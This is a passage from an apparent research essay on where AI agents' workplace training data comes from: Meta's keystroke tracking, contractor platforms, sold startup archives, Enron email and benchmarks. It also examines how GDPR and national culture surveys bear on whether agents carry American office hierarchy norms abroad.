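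For workplace norms, it matters most whether the tool recorded what people wrote or only how they moved the mouse. Arnold said the tool focused on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens. One employee disagreed after using Anthropic's Claude to analyse the tool's log files, and colleagues replicated her analysis. She found that Meta had attached the tool to its existing security software, which gave it access to code changes, web addresses and anything an employee copied and pasted. She wrote that someone with that much data could build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Arnold called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to address her specific claims, and her post later disappeared from the internal site.

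Meta's own documents support her on messages. In a question-and-answer document for staff, the company acknowledged that the tool would capture the contents of emails and direct messages sent to US personnel, wherever the sender was. Whatever the programme's focus, it collected records that can show how people address a superior or pass on a problem.

It also collected some European data. If an engineer in Dublin wrote to a colleague in California who had the tool running, it captured the exchange. Meta notified employees outside the United States that this could happen. A spokesperson for the Irish Data Protection Commission told Paul and Sterling that Meta had said neither EU employees' data nor the recording of screen content fell within the tool's "primary purpose". Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at noyb, argued that feeding an employee's chat into an AI model breaks the purpose limitation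 rule. Meta also said it could not look up or erase one person's data because it had separated the data from identifying information. On 1 June The Next Web reported that the Irish regulator had not opened a formal investigation.

These messages would give an agent a skewed picture of European offices. They include what the Dublin engineer writes to Americans, presumably in English, and leave out what she writes to the manager down the hall. She may well be blunter with the Americans than with her manager, or the reverse, and she may be slower to copy in a superior with one than with the other. A count of European senders in the dataset would overstate how much an agent could learn from it about how Europeans work with each other.

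In early June, Meta eased the programme's rules, letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC and reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). A petition against the programme had more than 1,500 signatures by then and later passed 1,800. The signatories worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. The pauses would also have changed the data, because employees are most likely to stop the recorder before complaining about a manager or discussing someone's performance, which are among the moments when norms of hierarchy and escalation matter most.

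A Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), which draws on Business Insider's reporting. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported the programme's suspension on 22 June, about two months after the announcement. Meta said it had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly, according to the University of Georgia's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. The programme was still suspended two months later. Meta has indicated that taking part would be optional if it brought the programme back.

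Meta has not said how it used the data or whether it trained any model on it, so the case is not yet evidence of how an agent behaves. It does show that a large American employer recorded its staff on a scale that would be hard to defend in Germany, and that protest and a security failure stopped the recording without a regulator intervening.

### Contractors in the United States

Handshake AI, part of an American careers platform for students and graduates, supplies some of the people whom developers pay to perform, write or grade tasks. Its *Working on projects from outside the United States* requires contractors to complete all work inside the country or its territories. Anyone who plans to be abroad for 14 or more consecutive days needs written confirmation from the project lead before working there, and the company may reject work done without it. Handshake AI says the rules protect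 its contractors, keep data secure and meet legal and compliance requirements, but it does not name a law.

Handshake AI requires its US contractors to have an American tax or social security number and a work authorisation that it supports. It accepts citizens, permanent residents, refugees and some foreign students, but excludes holders of the H-1B visa, which many foreign professionals use to work in the United States. The company explains that most of the excluded visas require an employer, and its contractors are not employees. People who are not authorised to work in the country can join only by invitation.

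These rules restrict where a contractor is located more than where she learned her job. A refugee who spent fifteen years in an accounts department in Kyiv may qualify and bring Ukrainian habits to her rubrics, while an Ohio accountant on a long assignment in Munich may not qualify. Still, a pool recruited this way must consist largely of people with American careers, and recruiters would have to make a deliberate effort to find enough people with other backgrounds to change what an agent learns.

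In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was working with Handshake AI to collect files from contractors' past and current jobs (summarised in Abdullahi 2026, *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*). OpenAI wanted the original Word documents, spreadsheets, slides or code, not summaries. Each submission paired a request, such as a manager's instructions, with the work the contractor produced in response. OpenAI stressed that contractors should have "actually done" the tasks, although it also accepted realistic invented examples.

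Such a pair preserves some norms better than others. Suppose the head of purchasing asks a clerk to reconcile the month's supplier invoices, and the clerk returns a spreadsheet with a note on the missing valves. The pair shows how the manager phrases an order and how the clerk documents a discrepancy. It leaves out any call the clerk made to the warehouse, and any conversation with a senior colleague about whether to bother the manager. The contractor must also remove personal and confidential information, and OpenAI suggested a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for this. If she deletes job titles along with names, the reader can no longer tell who outranked whom.

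OpenAI said it wanted a human baseline to compare its models against, and the internal document quoted by Wired mentions measuring performance but not training. Roytburg, however, describes the project as part of the industry's search for training data. Tests can also influence training, since developers work hardest on what they measure. But nobody outside OpenAI has shown that any model learned anything from these files.

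The reports also don't name the countries the files came from. If Handshake AI's general rule applied to the project, the contractors were mostly in the United States, but their earlier jobs could have been anywhere. A contractor who uploads a cleaned file may still be breaking a confidentiality agreement with a former employer. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told Wired that OpenAI was "putting a lot of trust in its contractors" to decide what was confidential.

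### The archives of closed companies

A company that shuts down leaves behind a much fuller record of office life, and often nobody is left who cares about keeping it secret. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* reproduces part of a Forbes report on cielo24, a transcription and captioning business. When its chief executive, Shanna Johnson, shut the company down, she sold 13 years of Slack messages, Jira tickets, emails and files from employees' drives as AI training data for "hundreds of thousands of dollars". SimpleClosure, a startup that handles the paperwork of closing a company, arranged the deal and has since built a marketplace for such sales called Asset Hub.

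An archive like this could teach an agent a lot about escalation. If a customer's captions arrive late, the ticket shows who took the complaint and when it reached someone senior, and the Slack thread may show what the staff thought about involving that person. Johnson's employees wrote these records with no AI company in mind, which makes the archive attractive to buyers but is also the reason for objecting to its sale. According to heise's *Lucrative internal data*, Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Forbes that it was unclear whether companies may sell such data, since it concerns identifiable people.

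The trade is still small. By April 2026, SimpleClosure had taken in more than a million dollars for almost 100 datasets, typically priced at $10,000 to $100,000 each, heise reports. If the total was only a little over a million, the average sale was near the bottom of that range and cielo24 was an exception. SimpleClosure's page for buyers, *Access startup native data*, advertises about 100 participating companies, more than 3 billion tokens and more than 50 million lines of code. That is little text for pretraining, but developers can give scarce data more weight or build training environments from it. micro1, which Forbes also quotes, sells AI labs a mock holding company in which agents practise financial tasks and calendar management. Its head said that accurate testing requires the "noise" of real workplaces.

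SimpleClosure does not advertise which countries the companies come from. Forbes mentions filings with the American tax authority, and heise describes the trade as a development in the United States, so most of the archives are probably American. They also come from startups backed by venture capital. In a firm of twelve people, a support worker may message the founder directly about a refund, which few American insurers would encourage. An agent that learned from these threads how to escalate problems might seem too informal at an insurer in Columbus, Ohio, and even more so at one in Stuttgart.

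SimpleClosure removes names, addresses, phone numbers and other personal data before a dataset leaves its platform. How it does this affects the norms a model can learn. If the software replaces each name with a consistent code, a model can still work out from the messages who gives orders to whom, but deleting the names would destroy much of that structure. Abdullahi reports that OpenAI considered acquiring data from closed businesses but dropped the idea because of concerns about removing personal information completely. The accounts of SimpleClosure's sales do not identify the labs that bought the archives.

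### Enron's mail and American occupations

Researchers who can't afford private archives have relied on Enron's email for two decades. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission collected the messages while investigating the Texan energy trading company's conduct in energy markets, then placed them in the public domain. The employees had no say in this. Few other companies' internal email has become available this way, so Enron has had a disproportionate influence on what researchers know about office email. Language models have also been trained directly on the archive, which makes up about a thousandth of the text in the Pile, a public training set that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020.

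More recent work borrows from the archive less directly. For *EmailBench*, a test of email agents from Microsoft, Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 65 artificial messages inspired by the themes and organisational relationships in Enron's mail instead of reproducing the originals, partly to avoid releasing private messages. The agent works in the mailbox of a persona named after Vince Kaminski, Enron's head of research. In one task, it sorts messages into folders called Raptor, Dynegy and FERC, after some financial vehicles, a rival company and the regulator.

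The benchmark probably transmits little of Enron's office culture. Only two of its 258 automatic checks cover sent messages, and most of the others test whether an answer contains the right words or whether the mailbox ends up in the right state. A language model also grades answers against 211 rubrics, mainly for qualities like correctness and completeness. Singh and colleagues chose their topics partly from what users of a prototype had asked for, which further reduces Enron's influence. But the agent still works within the relationships of an American company, so a developer who optimised for the test would be optimising for that setting.

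GDPval, OpenAI's test based on professionals' tasks, covers 44 occupations chosen using American statistics. Patwardhan and colleagues took the sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then picked the mostly digital jobs with the largest total wages in each sector. The procedure is transparent and makes sense for measuring economic value, but it would yield a different list with German or Indian statistics.

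Some of the occupations also imply a particular hierarchy. GDPval includes nurse practitioners, who in many American states may diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Nurses in Germany generally can't, so a doctor there might have to make a decision that an American nurse practitioner makes alone. A professional who writes a task for this occupation builds in American assumptions about when to escalate, even though nobody has recorded a workplace. Those assumptions would shape an agent's habits only if developers trained it towards the test.

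### Recordings from other countries

The strongest evidence that the data is not purely American comes from Outlier, a platform run by the San Francisco company Scale AI. More than 900,000 freelancers write prompts, rank chatbot answers and correct model output there. On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints on behalf of workers in Europe, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. It announced them as GDPR complaints in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*.

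The alleged recording resembles the data that developers of agents want. Up to 19 trackers log people's keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds while they work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video replaying a whole session. The complaints also concern repeated face scans and requests for personal data that, noyb alleges, Scale AI never answered.

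Scale AI calls the allegations unfounded and inaccurate, and says that Outlier discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). No regulator has ruled. Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single lead authority handles the cases, and the regulators in the four countries could reach different conclusions.

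It is also unclear whether the alleged session records were ever used to train agents. noyb's complaints concern tracking, partly by advertising and analytics tools, and the monitoring may have been mainly for supervising the freelancers. *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026) reported that the program Hubstaff could take screenshots of websites that Outlier workers visited, and a source at Scale said this was to ensure accurate pay. The freelancers' ratings and corrections, by contrast, are the product that Scale AI sells. A French physicist who rates one answer above another contributes a European judgement to a model, but a judgement about physics may have little to do with whom an agent should tell about a wrong invoice.

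Even so, the Outlier case shows that an American company has gathered work from Europeans on some scale, and noyb's account suggests that strict law did not prevent intensive recording. If the allegations are true, there may be more European data than the documents on Meta and Handshake AI suggest. Companies that break a law also have reason not to disclose it, so public records may understate collection where the rules are strict.

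The nationality of platform workers is hard to establish. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* traced a black market in European accounts for Outlier and similar platforms. Outlier bases pay on what is customary in each country, so a European account is valuable to someone in a poorer country. A developer could therefore believe that a German had graded a task when the grader had never worked in Germany. Much of the workforce below the specialist level is outside rich countries anyway. According to AFP, the sociologist Antonio Casilli found that most data labellers live in low-wage countries, although the sector is growing in the United States and Europe.

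An example from China is closer to office work than Outlier's rating tasks are. *EnterpriseClawBench*, a 2026 benchmark, draws on a Chinese company's archive of workplace sessions, so the records come from an actual company and their country of origin is clear. An agent developed against this benchmark would face requests as they arise in a Chinese firm. The benchmark shows that workplaces outside the United States also leave usable records. But one company can't represent China, just as Enron can't represent the United States, and the benchmark's existence doesn't establish that developers train on the same archive.

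Reports of Chinese or Indian employers recording office staff to train agents, as Meta did, are harder to find than reports of them recording physical work. In 2025 the Los Angeles Times described workers at Objectways, a data company in southern India, who folded towels with cameras strapped to their heads to provide footage for robots. The same year, Reuters reported from a Shanghai site of the robot maker AgiBot, where some 200 people steered about 100 humanoid robots through chores such as folding T-shirts. Recordings of such chores don't capture office norms, such as when to copy the head of purchasing into an email, but they show that companies in both countries will record work for AI when they have a use for it. The lack of office examples may therefore reflect secrecy, weak demand or thin reporting as easily as law.

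### What anyone has counted

The collections vary as much in what they contain, and in what developers have done with them, as in where they come from.

| Collection | Country | What it contains | Scale | Stated reason for geographic limit | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Model Capability Initiative | United States, plus messages from colleagues abroad | Keystrokes, clicks, screenshots, messages | Over 200 apps and sites, for about two months | None made public | Intended for training; actual use undisclosed |
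| Handshake AI contractors | United States, with others by invitation | Annotation, evaluation and other paid tasks | Undisclosed | Protection of contractors, data security, legal compliance | Work for AI developers |
| OpenAI's file requests | Probably mostly United States | Requests and finished files from real jobs | Undisclosed | None reported | Mainly evaluation |
| SimpleClosure archives | Probably mostly United States | Chat, tickets, email, code | About 100 companies | None stated | Sold to AI companies for training and testing |
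| Enron emails | United States | Email of about 150 employees | Over 500,000 messages | A US regulator released them | Research, public training sets, model for EmailBench |
| GDPval | Occupations chosen from US statistics | Tasks written by professionals | 1,320 tasks, 44 occupations | Selection by share of US GDP and wages | Evaluation |
| Outlier | Many countries, including four named in EU complaints | Prompts, ratings, corrections; alleged session tracking | Over 900,000 freelancers | No general limit | Training; use of tracking data unclear |
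| EnterpriseClawBench | China | Workplace sessions | One company | Built from one company's archive | Evaluation |

The rows can't be added up to find what percentage of workplace data is American, because the scales are in different units, several companies disclose none, and a single private contract could outweigh everything in the table. No known published audit has counted commercial workplace data by country. Researchers have counted other kinds of AI data by country, but each of their methods would miss something if applied to workplace data.

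One way to find out where a dataset came from is to locate its individual records. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) did this for two widely used image collections in *No Classification without Representation*. About 45% of the ImageNet images they could locate came from the United States, and only about 3% came from China and India together. Photographs often include coordinates. The nearest equivalent for a Slack thread is the office where each participant worked, which a seller may remove along with other personal data.

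Another method counts the organisations that make datasets. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) audited nearly 4,000 public datasets from 659 organisations in 67 countries. The number of countries and languages had grown over the years, but their relative representation had not improved significantly since 2013. Applied to workplace data, this method would assign the work of Outlier's French freelancers to San Francisco, and the OpenCUA recordings to the University of Hong Kong, where the project's lead research group is based, regardless of the annotators' own countries.

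*Dataset Geography* (Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2022) looked instead at what texts are about. It used software to identify the people, places and organisations in language datasets, linked each to a country, and compared the resulting distribution with where speakers of the language live. This could work well on office documents, which are full of tax authorities, banks and customers' addresses. But a clerk in Manila who handles refunds for an Ohio retailer produces documents full of American names, so the method would count her as American. That is about right for the retailer's refund rules but could be quite wrong for how she speaks to her team leader.

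## Separating the law from other causes of the imbalance

Europe has stricter privacy law than most of the United States and fewer documented recordings of office work, but the law may not explain the difference in recordings. Europe also has fewer AI companies and many more languages. Measuring the law's effect would require knowing what developers would have collected if Stuttgart had Ohio's laws and nothing else were different.

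### Firms before and after the GDPR

Economists can't assign privacy laws to countries at random, so they look for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes the rules for one group and leaves a similar group alone. The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, is one. The usual method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed:

$$\text{effect} = (Y^{EU}_{\text{after}} - Y^{EU}_{\text{before}}) - (Y^{US}_{\text{after}} - Y^{US}_{\text{before}})$$

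Here $Y$ might be the amount of data that an average firm stores. Europeans spoke the same languages before and after May 2018, so language can't account for a sudden change in $Y$. A worldwide trend can't either, because it affects both groups. The method assumes that the two groups would have kept moving in parallel without the law. Researchers can't verify this, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the law took effect.

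*The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2026) applies the method to trackers, the programs that follow visitors around the web, at 294 online publishers. An earlier version with the same title (2024) reports that publishers subject to the GDPR used an average of 7.35 more trackers than the comparison group before the law and 3.40 more afterwards. The estimated effect is therefore a reduction of 3.95 trackers per publisher, or 14.8% of the number expected without the law.

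Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, studied firms' data in general, using a large cloud provider's records on 16,281 European and 16,409 American firms from July 2015 to March 2020. They included only firms that used data centres on one side of the Atlantic, and compared firms in the same industry with similar initial cloud use. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law. Afterwards, the European firms' storage fell behind by 12.9% in the first year and 25.7% in the second, and their computation by 15.4% in the second. These figures are differences in logarithms, so 25.7% converts to an actual gap of about 23%. Slower growth would produce the same result as deletion, so European firms may not have deleted any data.

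The effect extended beyond websites and software companies. Manufacturers like the one in Stuttgart fell behind the most, by 40.4% in the second year, compared with 25.3% for software firms and 18.0% for other services. The results were similar for firms that used no other cloud provider and for start-ups, which seldom have their own servers, so the firms probably hadn't just moved their data elsewhere. If the law caused the decline, the decline should also be larger under stricter regulators. Demirer and colleagues found that it was 6.3 percentage points larger in countries where businesses considered the regulator strict, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference.

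### Why the figure doesn't transfer to workplace recordings

France's data protection authority, CNIL (2025), warns that findings about advertising technology, the subject of many GDPR studies, don't generalise to the whole economy. Demirer and colleagues largely avoid that problem by covering most industries. But they could see only how much data a firm stored, not what kind, so a firm that deleted its customers' browsing histories and kept all its clerks' emails would count as having cut back.

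The study also measures only what the GDPR added. Europe already had a data protection directive from 1995, Italy had its Workers' Statute from 1970, and Germany had its co-determination rule from 1972. The effects of these older laws cancel out of the comparison, as the effects of language do. But these laws may be bigger obstacles than the GDPR to recording a clerk's screen, so the full effect of European law on workplace recordings could be much larger than 26%.

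Finally, Demirer and colleagues left out multinationals, which can respond to a law by gathering data elsewhere. Drug companies can do this when they choose where to run clinical trials. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unintentionally, EU Data Protections Impede Development of New Medicines* summarises a working paper by Kang and Kao, which found that the companies most exposed to the GDPR ran about 18% fewer Phase II trials after it took effect and used fewer sites in the EU. These companies also formed fewer new partnerships, while work with existing partners grew modestly, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025). An AI developer that wants to buy a German manufacturer's emails would usually be a new partner.

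Koski (2025), in *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments*, compared large drug and biotechnology firms under strict privacy laws with American ones. Four years after the laws took effect, the regulated firms' research spending was about 39% lower than it would otherwise have been. The decline was larger among firms without foreign affiliates, which suggests that firms with affiliates could shift work abroad, though Koski did not observe any relocation directly. The 39% can't describe the whole industry, because Koski cites industry totals in which spending grew by 68% in Europe and 85% in the United States between 2010 and 2022. It probably reflects smaller firms, which cut back more. Koski also mentions lower costs and easier recruitment as reasons to run trials abroad.

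If strict law does push data collection abroad, it need not push it to the United States. *Clinical trials are moving to countries with fewer data protections* (Yom-Tov and Ofran, 2022) compared trial registrations before and after mid-2018. Early-phase trials rose in countries the paper classed as lacking data protection, with the largest increases in Pakistan, Turkey, Mexico, Hong Kong and Egypt. This is weak evidence, because many other things also changed in those countries in those years, and the classification is doubtful. It counts the United States as protected because of California's law, and Hong Kong as unprotected although it has a privacy ordinance and a regulator that enforces it.

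### LinkedIn's interrupted training

That regulator took part in the closest thing to a natural experiment on AI training data. In 2024 LinkedIn began training generative models on its members' profiles and posts, but excluded the EU, the rest of the European Economic Area and Switzerland from the start. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) attribute this exclusion to the GDPR in *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets*. The British regulator then raised concerns, and LinkedIn had suspended training on British members' data by 20 September, according to ICO's *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024). It did the same for Hong Kong members' data on 11 October, according to PCPD's *LinkedIn Will Commence Using Users’ Personal Data for Training Generative AI Models* (2025). LinkedIn kept using data from Singapore and, according to Bloomberg Law's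 *LinkedIn Returns to Training AI Models on EU and UK Users’ Data* (2025), from the United States.

LinkedIn stopped using British posts but continued using those of members in many countries where English is not the main language, so language can't explain the pattern. The company, the product and the kind of data were the same everywhere, and the regulators' position made the difference. LinkedIn already held the data, so it had no contractors to pay and no tasks to translate. The case therefore tests whether the law by itself can stop a company from using data, but it doesn't show how much the law matters when there are other obstacles.

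The law also only delayed the training. LinkedIn resumed in Britain and Hong Kong and started in the EU in late 2025. LinkedIn's changes for Ireland's regulator, the DPC (2025), included filters for potentially sensitive content on certain pages and groups, such as content related to trade unions. These filters could remove some posts in which Europeans discuss how to stand up to an employer, so the European data that reaches a model may not represent European workplaces well.

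Chen and colleagues argue that the pause harmed Hong Kong's labour market. Relative to Singapore, staff turnover rose by about 15% of its average, and job advertisements stayed up about 11% longer. The share of advertisements that led to a hire fell, then recovered after the pause ended. If they are right, a system can serve a country worse when it loses that country's data. But Chen and colleagues couldn't observe LinkedIn's algorithms, and their main comparison has only one affected market. The Hong Kong regulator also says the suspended training was for content creation, and a slightly worse writing aid is unlikely to make so many people change jobs.

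### What the rival causes predict

At least six causes other than privacy and labour law could make workplace data mostly American. Each would produce a pattern that the legal explanation does not predict.

| Cause | Pattern if this cause dominates | Pattern if privacy and labour law dominate |
|---|---|---|
| English language | Britain and Ireland supply records as readily as the United States | Britain and Ireland supply few, like other countries under GDPR-style rules |
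| Location of AI companies | French developers record French offices | French developers go abroad for recordings |
| Payroll and tax administration | Limits affect only paid contractors, and end when a local firm handles the payments | Limits affect recordings whoever pays |
| Customers' demand | German records appear as German sales grow | German records stay scarce despite the sales |
| Pay rates | Collection moves to countries with low wages | Low-wage EU countries supply no more than high-wage ones |
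| Confidentiality contracts and trade secrets | Banks and law firms withhold records in every country, even with names removed | The gap follows national borders, and removing names narrows it |

Pay rates are the easiest alternative cause to dismiss. An accountant in Pune costs much less than one in Ohio, so wages alone would make the data less American. Demand for American data is a better supported cause, since OpenAI chose the occupations in GDPval from American statistics although no privacy law prevented it from using German ones. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, even where privacy law is lax, which may be why the office archives known to be for sale in the United States come largely from companies that have closed.

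The location of AI companies is probably the most important of the six. A developer can most easily record its own staff, and most leading developers are American. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* puts annual venture capital investment over the past decade at 0.7% of GDP in the United States and 0.2% in the EU. EnterpriseClawBench, which uses a Chinese company's records, also fits this explanation, although one benchmark is weak evidence.

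These causes can overlap, so it may be impossible to assign each a percentage. Suppose an American developer can't lawfully record in Stuttgart, and would ignore the city anyway because the developer's staff can't read German. Either obstacle is enough to keep the developer out, so neither repealing the law nor translating the records would change anything by itself. A natural experiment on the law alone would therefore show no effect. It might show a large one a few years later, once translation had improved enough that language was no longer an obstacle.

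### Two limits, two explanations

Meta's decision to record office staff in the United States but exempt those in Europe suggests that law contributes to the imbalance. Meta already employed both groups, so it had no new payroll to set up, and they use many of the same tools. Pay and customer demand don't explain the difference either. But the programme covered only staff in the United States, whereas LinkedIn at first left out only Europe and its neighbours. European law doesn't explain why Meta didn't record staff at its offices in Singapore and India. Meta may have wanted to try the software in the United States first, or to avoid checking the law of every country where it has an office.

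Handshake AI's eligibility rules look more like administrative requirements than responses to privacy law. The company requires an American tax or social security number because of how it pays people. Its exclusion of H-1B visa holders is stronger evidence, because an H-1B holder in Ohio has the same privacy rights as a citizen there. Changing European privacy law would not make either excluded group eligible. Immigration and tax rules are also law, but they limit whom a company can pay, not what it can record.

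The rule that contractors must work inside the United States is harder to classify. Handshake AI's stated reasons include data security and legal compliance, which could refer to privacy law, tax or a client's contract. One test is whether the rule disappears when a local company employs the contractors and pays their taxes. Outlier already works with freelancers in many countries, so a sufficiently motivated company can arrange payment abroad.

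### Is the law secondary?

There is a good case that something other than the law causes the imbalance. Indian and Japanese employers can record staff fairly easily, yet hardly any known office data comes from either country, though collection there may go unreported. Companies that wanted European data have often obtained it, either through freelancers or after a year of talks with regulators. The cost of complying with European law also seems bearable for an AI company that spends billions on computing. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR had the same effect on firms as a 22% rise in the cost of data, which increased their total production costs by at most 0.6%.

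Businesses have also adapted to the GDPR without reducing their output. *Does privacy regulation harm content providers?* (Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, 2026) found that European news and media sites changed how they collected data but kept publishing and engaging readers about as well as American ones. *Regulation as opportunity* (Cao and Kretschmer, 2026) found that large American financial firms with more business in Europe had larger revenue gains after the GDPR, and survey data suggest that these firms invested more in machine learning.

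However, a 22% increase is an average over all kinds of data, most of which a firm can keep using if it does the paperwork. If a works council refuses to let recordings leave the company, the developer can't get them by paying 22% more. Contractors' tasks could make up the missing volume, but they couldn't replace the private exchanges between colleagues. So the law could greatly affect what agents can learn from European data even if it barely changes the amount.

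The law may also influence where AI companies grow. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after the GDPR took effect in 2018, especially with newer and data-related ventures. But American venture capital was already far ahead before then, so the GDPR can explain only a small part of the lead.

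The legal explanation is therefore most convincing for recordings of European employees. It is much weaker for tasks that contractors write, and it doesn't explain the shortage of known data from India or Japan. The Digital Omnibus could test this better, because it would loosen privacy law without changing national labour law. If developers then began to record offices in Ireland but not in Germany, works councils would be a more likely obstacle in Germany than the GDPR.

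## Questionnaires answered by employees and by models

Carry-over is possible only where office norms differ between the two countries. Most of the evidence of these differences comes from surveys of employees and managers, and some of the surveys are half a century old. Researchers have since asked language models some of the same questions, and the models' answers often resemble those of Americans.

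### Power distance

The best-known surveys are by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared IBM employees in 40 countries. He matched them by occupation, and since they all worked for the same company, he attributed the remaining differences in their answers to nationality. One difference was in power distance, the extent to which the less powerful people in a country expect and accept power to be distributed unequally.

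The current version of the questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013, has 24 questions on six dimensions of culture, and four of them measure power distance. Respondents rate how important it would be, in an ideal job, to have a boss they can respect (question 2) and a boss who consults them on decisions about their work (question 7). They also say how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss (question 20), and whether companies should at all costs avoid giving some subordinates two bosses (question 23). All answers run from 1 to 5. The formula, as *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) sets it out, is

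$$\text{PDI} = 35(m_7 - m_2) + 25(m_{20} - m_{23}) + C$$

where $m_k$ is a country's mean answer to question $k$, and $C$ is a constant that the researcher chooses. On questions 2 and 7, a 1 means "of utmost importance". On question 20 it means "never", and on question 23 "strongly agree". A country therefore scores higher if its employees care less about having a say, care more about respecting the boss, report more fear of contradicting the boss, and object more to having two bosses.

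Suppose the mean answers to questions 7, 2, 20 and 23 are 2.0, 1.8, 2.6 and 2.8 in one country, and 2.4, 1.6, 3.4 and 2.4 in another. The first country scores $35 \times 0.2 + 25 \times (-0.2) = 2$ plus the constant, and the second scores $35 \times 0.8 + 25 \times 1.0 = 53$ plus the constant. The mean answers differ by at most 0.8, but the scores differ by 51 points, almost as much as Hofstede's scores for the United States (40) and Saudi Arabia (95).

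The constant cancels out when a researcher subtracts one country's score from another's, but it affects every score taken alone. Hofstede warned in 2013 that researchers can't expect new groups of respondents to reproduce his published scores, although they usually reproduce the differences between countries. He also insisted that researchers compare only matched groups, such as students with students. Researchers who give the questionnaire to a language model have no obvious way to do this.

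### Whom managers consult

Carry-over concerns what people do, but power distance is an attitude. GLOBE, a project led by the management scholar Robert House, came a little closer to measuring behaviour. It asked middle managers at food processors, financial firms and telecoms companies in 62 societies how their society is and how it ought to be. Where managers reported more power distance, they generally wanted less. Their descriptions of how things are provide the better standard for judging carry-over, though an employer might prefer an agent that behaves as the staff wish their colleagues would.

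*Cultural Values, Sources of Guidance, and their Relevance to Managerial Behavior* (Smith, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) reports the survey most relevant to escalation. It covered middle managers in 47 countries, typically about a hundred in each. The managers considered eight common events, such as a subordinate doing consistently poor work or another department failing to provide support. For each event, they rated how much each of eight sources of guidance affected what happened: formal rules, unwritten rules, subordinates, outside specialists, colleagues at the same level, the superior, their own experience, and beliefs widely held in their country.

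People in some countries give higher ratings to everything, so Smith and colleagues subtracted each country's average rating from its scores. They then combined four of the sources into an index of "verticality", which rises when managers rely on their superior and on formal rules, and falls when they rely on their own experience and on their subordinates. The mean score across countries was 1.4, with a standard deviation of 17.4.

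| Country | Power distance (Hofstede) | Verticality (Smith and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 35 | −28.2 |
| Netherlands | 38 | −33.7 |
| United States | 40 | 5.2 |
| Japan | 54 | 7.7 |
| France | 68 | −8.0 |
| China | 80 | 12.0 |

The power distance scores for Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and France appear in *Hofstede's Dimension Values Around the World*, a table from AFS-USA, which runs student exchanges. Germany, the Netherlands and the United States score within five points of each other, so by this measure an agent that learned hierarchy from American workplaces should fit in well in German ones. On verticality, however, American managers score close to the Japanese and 33 points above the Germans. That gap is almost two standard deviations, or about a third of a point per source on the original five-point rating scale.

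So the earlier example, in which clerks in Ohio write to the supplier themselves and clerks in Stuttgart take the problem to the head of purchasing, may have the two countries reversed. An agent that had learned from American managers might refer more problems upwards than its German colleagues expect. But the evidence is weak. The respondents were managers, not clerks, most of them were attending training programmes, and the American ones came disproportionately from the southwest. The index also combines following rules with asking the boss, which are different habits.

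Across all the countries, power distance and verticality had a correlation of 0.60, so a country's power distance allows a fair guess at how often its managers look to their boss. Hofstede's dimensions and those of two other values surveys together accounted for 46% of the variation in verticality. None of these values predicted how much managers relied on colleagues at their own level.

### Objections to national scores

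The most common complaint is that the data is old. According to *Frequently asked questions*, a page from The Culture Factor, the consultancy that publishes Hofstede's scores, IBM collected the first answers between 1967 and 1973. The traditional figures for Germany and Japan, for example, therefore come largely from people who are now retired. Researchers have since added countries and updated some scores, most recently in a 2022 study that brought the total to 102 countries.

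Newer measurements can differ a lot from older ones. *Calibrated to Whom?* lists a later study that put Saudi Arabia's power distance at 72 instead of 95, which would cut the gap to the United States from 55 points to 32. Surveys can also rank countries in opposite orders. In Hofstede's table, Japan scores 46 for individualism and the United States scores 91. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), a study of the advice that models give, uses World Values Survey scores on a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), where Japan scores 4.07 and the United States 3.52. Strongly individualist advice to Japanese users would therefore look badly adapted by Hofstede's scores and well adapted by the World Values Survey scores.

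A more damaging objection concerns the questionnaire itself. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, analysed answers from 22,863 people in 57 countries to three of the module's six scales. For the 51 countries that also had a published power distance score, the correlation between new and published scores was only 0.17. The four questions also failed to measure one thing. Researchers check this with Cronbach's alpha, which for standardised answers to $k$ questions with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ is

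$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

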